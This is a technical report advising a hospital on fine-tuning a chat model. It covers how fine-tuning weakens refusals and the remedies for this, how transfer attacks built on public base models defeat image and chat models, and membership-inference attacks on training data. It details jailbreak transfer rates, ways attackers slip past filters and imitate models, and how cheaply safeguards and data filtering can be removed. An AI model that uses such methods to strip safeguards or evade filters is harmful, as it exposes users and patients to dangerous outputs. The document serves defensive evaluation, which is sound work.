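The simplest remedy is to mix some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then trains the model to refuse as well as to predict the notes. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding just 3% safety examples, or a few hundred, made LLaMA models substantially safer, with little loss on standard benchmarks. At that rate, the hospital would add about 300 examples to its 10,000 notes and do roughly 3% more training. Bianchi and colleagues also found that too many safety examples made the models refuse safe requests that looked like unsafe ones.

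This result is old, and it is about creating refusals rather than keeping them, because the original LLaMA had no safety training to lose. The 3% figure also may not suit discharge notes. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues argue in *Do as I do (safely)* that fine-tuning on a specific task carries different risks from fine-tuning on general instructions, because the data are structured differently.

The hospital should add its safety examples during or after fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection, but ten safety examples afterwards restored refusals. If the model starts refusing too much, the hospital should first reduce the number of safety examples. Adding many harmless questions that sound alarming, with helpful answers, is riskier because *Safety Offset Learning* found that such data can weaken refusals.

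### Leaving out the most damaging examples

Some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others, so a team could score its examples and drop the worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a score that uses two reference directions. The danger direction points from the original weights to those of a copy trained on unsafe answers. The safety direction points to those of a copy with extra safety training. The researchers calculate how one training step on an example would change each weight matrix m, scale that change to length 1, and call it uₘ. The score is

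risk = Σₘ (uₘ·dₘ − uₘ·sₘ),

where dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also scaled to length 1.

Suppose a matrix had only two weights, with danger direction d = (1, 0) and safety direction s = (0, 1). An example that moves the weights by (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second example that moves them by (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, because it also moves the model away from safety. Using the danger direction alone would rank the first example higher, at 0.8 against 0.6.

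To test the score, the researchers ranked the examples in two public instruction datasets, took 1,000 examples at each of five levels of risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
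| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

The score clearly identifies risky examples, but the experiments trained each model on a single risk level. A team would more likely remove the riskiest examples from a full dataset, and the experiments don't measure how much that would help. The main results also cover only safety, not accuracy on the task. The riskiest notes might be the ones about overdoses and poisonings, which the hospital's model needs to learn from.

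Scoring needs a separate gradient calculation for every example, which is about as much work as one extra pass through the data. The hospital would also have to train the reference copies, including an unsafe one that it must then guard or delete. It could reduce this work by scoring with a smaller model of the same family, since scores from Qwen3 8B also ranked risk correctly for the 32B version. Scores from a different family are less useful. When the researchers used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama, training Llama on even the lowest-risk group produced a model that answered 28% of harmful requests.

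The fine-tuning data in these experiments were all harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not protect against a hostile developer, who could use the same scores to find the most damaging examples.

### Training less

The same study supports a less demanding remedy, limiting how far the weights move. As Qwen3 8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Early on, when the weights were moving fastest, an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed. Most other combinations of model and data showed a similar delay, but Llama 3.1 8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca.

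Qwen3 8B's safety score also depended on the amount of training data. It was 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000. The researchers also chose a higher learning rate when they wanted a larger loss of safety.

A team can therefore lower the learning rate, make fewer passes through the data and save copies of the model along the way. If refusals drop sharply late in training, an earlier copy may have learned most of the task and still refuse. Fewer passes also take less computing. But the resulting model may not have learned the task fully, which the team can measure on held-out notes.

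### RefusalGuard

*RefusalGuard* describes a more precise remedy, which lets the model change freely except in the directions that matter for refusal. The method works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each position and layer of the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a hidden state typically has 4,096 numbers.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers find a few directions in the base model's hidden states that are linked to refusal. They store these as the columns of a matrix B, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The matrix P = BBᵀ picks out the part of any change that lies along the refusal directions.

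Next, they freeze the base model and train small edits to the hidden states at selected layers. An edit turns a hidden state h into

h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R and W have only a few rows. Roughly speaking, Rh reads a few features of the hidden state, Wh + b calculates new values for them, and Rᵀ writes the difference back. Only R, W and b change during training.

The training objective has two parts:

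L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ mean ‖P(h̃ − h)‖².

The first part is the usual loss for predicting the target answer y from the input x. The second is a penalty on edits along the refusal directions, averaged over the edited positions and training examples and summed over the edited layers. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

For example, a hidden state might have three numbers and one refusal direction, (1, 0, 0). An edit of (0.3, 0.4, 0) has length 0.5, but only the 0.3 lies along the refusal direction, so the penalty is λ × 0.09. An edit of (0, 0.5, 0) has the same length and no penalty. Training can still move the hidden state along the refusal direction if that improves task performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

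The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on harmless data, using either ordinary LoRA or RefusalGuard, and tested each model on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates across the three sets.

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
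| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA (medical exams) | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenOrca (instructions) | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

The method lowered accuracy on medical questions by 1.7 percentage points. In a separate experiment on Llama, the researchers varied λ. With no penalty, the attack success rate was 41% and the usefulness score was 78.1%. With λ at 0.1, these figures were 12% and 77.2%, and at 0.5 they were 7% and 74.9%. The original model's attack success rate was also 7%. The version with no penalty used the same kind of edits, so the penalty accounts for the improvement.

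The paper gives no training times, but the penalty should add little computation. With four refusal directions, it takes about 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 multiplications for each edited position, about a thousandth of the number needed to multiply a vector by one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The hospital's software also has to apply the edits whenever the model runs, which is a greater inconvenience.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ten harmful examples. Llama's attack success rate was between 0.9% and 2.0% with RefusalGuard, compared with 69% to 75% with LoRA. However, accuracy on GSM8K was nine points lower than with LoRA. This experiment resembles an attack in which a contributor slips harmful examples into the hospital's data and the hospital still trains with the penalty. It does not cover someone who steals the weights, because they can train the model without any penalty.

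Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. After training on GSM8K with RefusalGuard, Llama refused at least 95% of harmful requests, yet the study rated about a quarter of its replies at or near the maximum for harmfulness. The GSM8K exact-match scores are also higher than the accuracy scores, although the paper describes exact match as the stricter measure. RefusalGuard is promising, but another team needs to repeat the results before anyone relies on them.

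### Repairing the model after training

If fine-tuning has already weakened refusals, the hospital can give the model more safety training or edit its weights directly. Hossain and colleagues think these repairs are mainly useful to companies that control fine-tuning for their customers. The hospital has the same control because it trains and runs the model itself.

Extra safety training takes little work if a few examples are enough, as they were for Guo and colleagues. It could again make the model refuse too often, and the hospital would have to check that the model still writes good notes.

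A direct edit changes Δ, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. If d is the danger direction, scaled to length 1, the hospital could remove the part of Δ that lies along it:

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·d)d.

With Δ = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The calculation is easy once the hospital has d, but finding d requires training an unsafe copy. Indirect evidence suggests that such edits could work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the weights of chat models along the safety direction made the models safer, while moving them along the danger direction made them less safe. They moved the weights before any fine-tuning, so the result does not show how well an edit would repair a fine-tuned model or how much it would erase of what the model learned for its task.

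The hospital could also shrink the whole of Δ, which for a LoRA adapter means multiplying BA by a number below 1. According to the formula in the previous section, the damage to refusals grows with the square of Δ, so multiplying by 0.7 would leave about 49% of the damage. The formula is only accurate for small changes, and the model would also lose some of what it learned. But this method requires no training, so the hospital can test several values in an afternoon.

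### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that reads each request or reply and blocks the harmful ones. It does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make the discharge notes worse, although it may block a doctor's legitimate question about an overdose. It also needs extra computing. Llama Guard 3, the filter Wang, Zhang and colleagues used to judge replies, has a version with 8 billion parameters, as many as the hospital's own model.

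Filters also offer some protection against hostile users who can only send queries. These users cannot switch the filter off, though they can look for wording that gets past it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Making refusals hard to remove

Tamper-resistant training tries to build protection into the weights before release, which is necessary to stop an attacker who has them. Some methods simulate attacks during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them, and others disrupt the internal features the model uses to produce harmful answers.

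Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may comply with harmful requests but be unable to give useful help. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing it was. For every model, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74.

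Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, one of them with a method called Circuit Breakers. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments with ten harmful examples, Circuit Breakers cut Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on one set of requests from 70.5% to 23%. A defence can therefore look fairly strong against one attack and still fail when an attacker tries many.

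This may explain why early claims about tamper resistance have held up poorly. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best result in other teams' tests was only several hundred steps. Steph Guerra, a researcher interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), says her team found it easy and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models. She adds that it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve tamper-resistant ones.

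### Filtering the pre-training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. The model should then have less dangerous knowledge to reveal, even if someone removes its refusals.

Early results for language models were encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that filtering out text on certain biological topics left general abilities unaffected. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added later.

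*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) shows the limits of this approach in another kind of model. The researchers, from the institute and elsewhere, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 on average and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. Much of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

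Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and reversing it in them took more computing power. Even so, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for about $80. The restored models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but they lost far less ability than they regained. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. They estimate that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* language model would also cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had a suitable dataset.

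*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025), an earlier study of the genome model Evo 2, supports the same conclusion. Evo 2's developers had excluded human-infecting viruses from its training data, but fine-tuning on related viruses restored the ability they had tried to prevent in less than an hour on one processor. The researchers also found signs that the model had retained some of the knowledge despite the filtering.

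These are specialised biological models, so the exact figures do not carry over to a chat model. The hospital cannot filter the training data of a model that someone else has already trained, but it can choose a base model whose developer filtered the data. That may limit what a thief can get out of the model at first, but it would not preserve refusals.

### The hospital's choice

A sensible first attempt is to train a LoRA adapter with a low learning rate and few passes through the data, mixing in about 300 safety examples. This costs little and needs no special software. The hospital should save several copies of the adapter during training and use one set of harmful prompts to choose among them. It should keep a different set for the final test, because the chosen copy may have done well on the first set partly by luck. It should also put a filter on the query interface.

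If refusals still weaken, the hospital can first try reducing the adapter's effect or adding a few more safety examples. If that fails, it can train again with RefusalGuard, whose results on medical questions are the closest published match to the hospital's case. None of these methods would protect the refusals of a stolen or published copy, so the hospital should assume that anyone with the weights can remove them.

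Before training, the hospital should write down what would count as failure. It must run the final test with the filter off, because a filter can hide damage to the model. With 200 harmful prompts, as in the earlier example, the method has failed to preserve refusals if six prompts change from refusal to answer and none change the other way, because chance would produce a split this one-sided only about 3 times in 100. The method has also failed if a clinician finds even one new answer that someone could use to hurt a patient, or if the model passes only because it now refuses ordinary medical questions.

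## Testing the model with inputs crafted on its public base model

Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gives the hospital only limited protection against transfer attacks, in which an attacker crafts inputs on the public base model. The two models are very similar internally, so an input that makes the base model fail will often make the hospital's model fail too. The attacker can craft this input without querying the hospital's model.

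### Why attacks carry over

The reason is easiest to see in one layer of a network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix is W₀ in the base model and W₀ + Δ in the fine-tuned model. If an attacker changes the layer's input by a small amount δ, the output moves by

W₀δ in the base model, and
W₀δ + Δδ in the fine-tuned model.

Suppose the perturbation δ moves the base model's output by W₀δ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and fine-tuning adds Δδ = (−0.5, 0.2). The fine-tuned model's output then moves by (2.5, 4.2), which has length about 4.9, so the attack keeps almost all of its effect even though the attacker did not know Δ. It would fail if Δδ cancelled most of W₀δ, but ordinary fine-tuning has no particular tendency to do that. In real models, small differences can build up across many layers, and attacks become less reliable as fine-tuning moves the model further from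 its base.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models share weaknesses. They compared 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts it represented most alike internally. Two models counted as similar if they grouped the prompts in the same way. They then gave every model the same 10,329 attack prompts from a public benchmark and collected ten replies to each.

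Transfer was measured by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a model can be vulnerable to attacks made on a dissimilar model.

### The attacker's problem for images

Researchers have studied this kind of attack for longer in image models, where the attacker's problem is simple to write down. Let f(x) be the features that the base model computes from an image x. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

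max D(f(x), f(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

D measures how far apart two sets of features are, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3% of that range, which people rarely notice.

The formula does not use the correct answer, the task or any part of the fine-tuned model, so the attacker needs only the base model and the image. If the features no longer describe the image, anything the customer has built on them receives a false description. This version of the attack makes the model give a wrong answer, but the attacker does not choose which one.

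### Attacks made on CLIP

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that matches images with text, and many other vision systems use its image encoder. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, used public CLIP encoders to attack more than 20 of these systems. Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment, treats the image as a grid of small patches. It measures the change in each patch's features with the cosine similarity,

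cos(f, f′) = f·f′ / (‖f‖ ‖f′‖),

which is 1 when the original features f and the altered features f′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker makes this number as low as possible for every patch, so that no region of the image keeps its meaning.

The table shows some of the results with a limit of 8. All the altered images were made using the same CLIP encoder, and higher scores are better.

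| Task | System | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | SAN | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Detecting types of object seen in training | OV-DETR | 55.7 | 21.6 |
| Detecting new types of object | OV-DETR | 30.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing captions | LLaVA | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| Answering questions about images | LLaVA | 54.1 | 37.6 |

Question answering suffered least. Hu and colleagues suggest that models doing this task can often guess the answer from the question's wording, so they depend less on the image. Detecting new types of object suffered more than detecting familiar ones, probably because it relies more on what CLIP learned in pre-training.

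The attacker did not need the model's exact encoder. LLaVA's scores fell sharply even though it uses a larger CLIP encoder than the one the researchers attacked. Attacks made on encoders with the same architecture but trained to classify images transferred much less well, so shared pre-training seems to matter more than shared architecture.

### Attacks made on the Segment Anything Model

A customer's task may be very different from anything the base model learned to do. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, studied this with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in images. They attacked models fine-tuned to outline shadows, camouflaged objects, or organs in CT scans. The developers of these models had trained a new output stage for each task and adapted SAM's image encoder by adding small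 modules (LoRA for the CT model).

The researchers scored the CT model with the Dice score,

100 × 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of the model's outline + area of the correct outline).

If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 80. The model scored 81.88 on unaltered scans. With a limit of 10, a standard transfer attack made on SAM reduced the score to 40.83. The researchers' own method reduced it to 5.22, so the model's outlines barely overlapped the correct ones.

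The standard attack was weaker because fine-tuning for CT scans had changed how the encoder responds to its input, so the input change that works best against SAM no longer works best against the CT model. To account for this, Xia and colleagues added random variation to the calculation, imitating fine-tuning they could not see. Adding this step alone to the standard attack lowered the score to 6.34.

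The standard attack worked almost as well as the new one on images of camouflaged objects, which are ordinary photographs similar to those SAM was trained on. A hospital that tests a medical model with one standard attack could therefore overestimate the model's safety, because a better-prepared attacker would still succeed.

### Models with few trained weights

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, a method that trains small modules alongside the existing layers. They fine-tuned three image models, which different developers had pre-trained in different ways, on each of ten classification datasets. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with images altered using the base model, again with a limit of 10. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the models misclassified.

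| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (trained on labelled images) | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DINO (trained on images without labels) | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

These figures include mistakes that the models would have made without any attack. They also depend on the number of classes. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, and many of the attacked models did about as badly on ten-class datasets.

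On average, the models with few trained weights were slightly more vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed base weights, which leave more of the base model's weaknesses in place. The LoRA formula supports this explanation, since the adapter changes the effect of δ by BAδ. At rank 8, A responds to only eight directions, and a change in a random direction would have, on average, about 0.2% of its squared length in them. An adapter therefore has few ways to interfere with an attack, although a large BA could still have some effect.

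The difference in the averages comes almost entirely from DINO, and for AugReg the order is reversed. The attack may have been too strong to show a difference, since most of the models were already wrong nearly every time. An older, weaker attack separated the methods more clearly, with average error rates of 50.7% for full fine-tuning, 63.2% for LoRA and 66.5% for AdaptFormer. The extra exposure is probably real, but it is not a good reason for the hospital to give up LoRA, which preserved refusals much better than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

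### Does the attacker control the exact pixels?

A common objection to this research is that it gives the attacker too much control. In all three studies, the researchers altered image files directly, and the model received exactly those files. Outside the laboratory, a camera, a printer or a change of lighting could destroy such small alterations. Someone who can edit a CT scan between the scanner and the model could also replace it with another patient's scan, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

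The objection is a good one for scans that never leave the hospital's own systems. It is weaker when outsiders supply the files and so control the exact pixels, such as when a partner clinic sends scans or patients upload photographs of a rash. A clinician looking at a scan might also notice that it had been replaced, but probably not that it had been altered.

This objection mostly does not apply to text, because a chat model normally receives exactly the characters the user typed, and the user does not need to hide the change from anyone.

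### Attacks on language models

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied prompts that get past a chat model's refusals. They assume an attacker who has the public base model and knows that the target was derived from it, but who has never seen the target's weights or training data and cannot query it while preparing the attack. The hospital's attacker is in a better position, because a user with a password can also query the model while preparing the attack.

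The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on five datasets of general instructions, computer code and mathematics. They prepared attacks for 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if the same prompt worked on both the base model it was made on and the fine-tuned model. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models still refused almost all the harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary refusal test, unlike the models in earlier sections whose refusals fine-tuning had weakened.

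The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, across the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. The middle column gives the rate for prompts made on two related models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, the latter of which other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2.

| Base of the attacked models | Older method, made on their own base | Older method, made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | New method, made on their own base |
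|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 1.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 | 19.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8 | 9.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 2.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 9.8 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6 | 21.8 | 85.6 |

Prompts made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on descendants of Llama 2 7B, and 9.2% of the time on average on descendants of the other seven bases. Some of this gap may exist because some bases are harder to attack than others, so it is fairer to compare prompts on the same models. On the descendants of those seven bases, prompts made with the older method on each model's own base worked 21.5% of the time on average, a little over twice as often as the prompts from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna. DeepSeek was the only exception.

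Prompts crafted on one model won't necessarily work on models fine-tuned from another, even if the two share a brand name. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have the same developer, but their weights come from separate training runs, and prompts crafted on the 7B model almost never worked on models fine-tuned from the 13B model.

The new method worked much better than the older one and depended less on having the right base. Many of its prompts worked more than 60% of the time on descendants of a different base, although prompts from the matching base usually worked best. On the base models, the new method succeeded 87% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 96% for Llama 3 8B. Comparing these rates with the table suggests that about four in five prompts that worked on a base model also worked on its descendants.

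Tan and colleagues also tested whether the base model's internal activations can be used to predict which attacks will transfer. Given only the activations of Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier predicted whether a prompt would work on an unseen fine-tuned model with about 75% accuracy or more. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's internal representations in place.

The customer's fine-tuning method made little difference. Success rates were zero to four points higher on LoRA versions than on fully fine-tuned ones, too small a gap to mean much with 100 requests. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the rates by 5 to 13 points. The attack also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on LoRA versions of two 70-billion-parameter models.

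All these base models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the training data were medical. The rates for a newer model fine-tuned on discharge notes could be quite different, so the hospital has to measure the rates on its own model.

### The replay test

In a replay test, the hospital or a security firm prepares attack inputs on the public base model, then gives them unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The testers need three comparisons to interpret the result. Suppose they use 100 harmful requests and get these results from the fine-tuned model.

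| Form of the request | Harmful answers | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | Refusals without an attack |
| With random text of the same length as the attack | 2 | Sensitivity to any unusual input |
| With an attack made on an unrelated base | 10 | Weaknesses that many models share |
| With an attack made on the hospital's own base | 40 | Weaknesses that many models share, plus those inherited from the base |

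The difference between 40 and 10 is the extra risk from the public base. The testers can check whether it is due to chance by comparing the results request by request, as in the refusal test. If 34 requests succeeded only with the attack from the hospital's own base and 4 only with the attack from the unrelated base, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. If the two attacks had succeeded equally often, the model would have a general weakness, and switching to a less popular base would probably not help much.

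The testers also have to report how often the attacks worked on the base model. If 50 of the 100 did, and 40 of those also worked on the fine-tuned model, then 80% carried over. Without the figure of 50, a low result could mean either that the fine-tuned model is resistant or that the attacks were too weak to work on either model. For the same reason, the testers should try more than one attack method, since the older method in Tan and colleagues' study would have made most of the models look far safer than they were.

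As in the refusal test, the testers should collect several replies to each prompt. For their ten replies, Angell and colleagues used the average harm score, which measures how reliably a prompt works, and the highest score, which shows whether it ever works. The hospital should look at both, because a user with a password can send the same prompt again.

The test works the same way for an image model. The random comparison is noise with the same limit on each pixel, and the hospital has to subtract the mistakes the model makes on unaltered images. It should also repeat the test with several limits. A model that fails at a limit of 2 is more vulnerable than one that fails only at 10, where some people may begin to see the change.

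### Adversarial training and robust base models

Adversarial training means adding altered inputs to the training data, paired with the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After they trained an AugReg model on images altered by their own attack, it correctly classified 87.8% of images newly altered by that attack and 90.5% of images altered by the older method.

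Training on the older attack gave much less protection. The resulting model was right 97.9% of the time under that attack, but only 26.3% under the newer one. Adversarial training can therefore seem more effective than it is if the tester uses the same attack as the trainer. The model trained on the newer attack had broader protection but was less accurate on unaltered images, scoring 90.5% compared with 97.7% for the model trained on the older one.

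A team can also start from a base model whose developer used adversarial training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with such a base, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after LoRA. Both rates are far lower than for ordinary bases, though this base also had a different design. Attacks succeeded almost ten percentage points more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, even though the two methods were about equally accurate on normal images. This is the clearest sign that LoRA leaves an image model more vulnerable, so a team using a robust base should test both methods.

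### Filters and other defences for chat models

Tan and colleagues tested several defences against their new attack. The table gives the success rate that remained, in per cent.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| Filter for unnatural text | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| Written reminder to behave safely | 64.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 |
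| Safety examples in the fine-tuning data | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 51.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 54.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| Secret rearrangement of the weights | 18.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 23.4 |

The filter blocked prompts that didn't look like normal writing, so it had no effect on these, which read naturally. Safety examples helped only a little, so the hospital should not expect the ones in its training data to stop a determined attacker.

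The last row shows a new defence that Tan and colleagues call PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the customer secretly reorders and rescales parts of the base model without changing its answers. For example, swapping two units in a layer makes no difference if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. This is meant to keep the attacker's public copy from matching the model that the customer fine-tunes.

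The measured effect is large but hard to explain. The rearranged model gives the same answers as the public one, so any prompt that defeats the public model also defeats the rearranged one before fine-tuning begins. The defence can work only if fine-tuning changes the rearranged model differently from how it would change the public one. Reordering should not cause that, because each unit receives the same training updates wherever it is. Rescaling could, but Tan and colleagues report no noticeable change in how well the models did their tasks. Another team should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

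Keeping the base model's name secret is also weak protection. Tan and colleagues cite research that identified a model's base from its replies with more than 90% accuracy. An attacker may not need the right base at all. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless prompts, and attacks crafted using the imitator then worked better on the original. The attacker's queries would all look innocent, although limiting their number would slow the imitation.

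A filter that checks the model's replies may be more useful for the hospital, since a harmful answer is harmful however natural the prompt looked. None of the defences in the table works this way. If the filter is public, an attacker can download it too and prepare prompts that get past both the model and the filter. The hospital should therefore run the replay test twice, once on the model alone and once with the filter on, using some attacks that the testers prepared with a copy of the filter.

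## Measuring whether outsiders can tell who was in the training data

A model that answers correctly and refuses harmful requests can still reveal whose records its developer used. If a general hospital trains a model on records from all its patients, membership in the training data shows only that someone was once a patient there. *LEAK IT* (Maricato, 2026) cites work by Knolle and colleagues for the point that membership in a disease-specific model's training data reveals that the person has the disease. The hospital would face this problem if it trained a separate model on notes from its HIV clinic, for example.

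A membership test needs a candidate text, and an attacker who has a patient's complete discharge note can read the diagnosis without a test. But an attacker may have only part of the note, such as the opening paragraphs that an employer or insurer received, with the condition left out. According to Maricato, Knolle and colleagues found that partial records were enough to identify some individuals as members. The hospital can also use membership tests to measure how much its model has memorised.

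### From a loss threshold to a comparison with the base model

Training lowers the loss on the training notes, so the simplest test checks how well the model predicts the candidate. For a text x of L tokens, it calculates the average log-probability

s₁(x) = (1/L) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

and labels x a member if the result is above a chosen threshold. The weakness of this test is that any model predicts some texts well. A routine note full of stock phrases gets a high score whether or not it was in the training data.

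A better test subtracts the score that the public base model gives to the same text:

s₂(x) = (1/L) Σ [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) − log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ₀)].

Suppose a routine note scores −1.0 on the fine-tuned model and −1.2 on the base model, while an unusual note scores −2.0 and −3.1. The first test uses only the fine-tuned model's score, so it ranks the routine note higher. The second test subtracts the base model's score, which gives 0.2 for the routine note and 1.1 for the unusual one. It ranks the unusual note higher because the model's prediction of that note improved far more during fine-tuning.

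The comparison still mixes two effects, because fine-tuning on discharge notes helps the model predict both the notes it was trained on and ones it has never seen. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 for the training texts and 0.331 for unseen texts from the same source. More than four-fifths of the improvement on the training texts therefore did not depend on their being in the training data.

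### Self-prompt calibration

The ideal reference would be a model that had learned the hospital's style but none of its notes. An attacker could train one on similar notes, but rarely has any. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack, SPV-MIA, that uses the target model to generate similar notes. The attacker gives the target short snippets of public text to continue, then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the results and uses that copy as the reference.

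The attack also changes what it measures. It makes N pairs of slightly reworded versions of the candidate, x⁺ and x⁻, and calculates how far the original's probability exceeds their average:

V(x) = p(x) − (1/2N) Σ [p(xₙ⁺) + p(xₙ⁻)].

A model that has learned only the general style should assign about the same probability to the original and the rewordings, whereas one that has memorised the original will assign a higher probability to its exact wording. The final score is V on the target model minus V on the reference model.

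Fu and colleagues tested the attack on four language models and three datasets, with the models fine-tuned using LoRA for up to ten passes through the training data. With the threshold set to mislabel 1% of non-members as members, the attack found 46.9% of members on average. The comparison with the base model found about 10%, and the loss threshold found 1.2%, barely better than guessing. The attack was also fairly easy to carry out, since it did almost as well with 1,000 queries as with 10,000, and using snippets unrelated to the training data made it only slightly worse.

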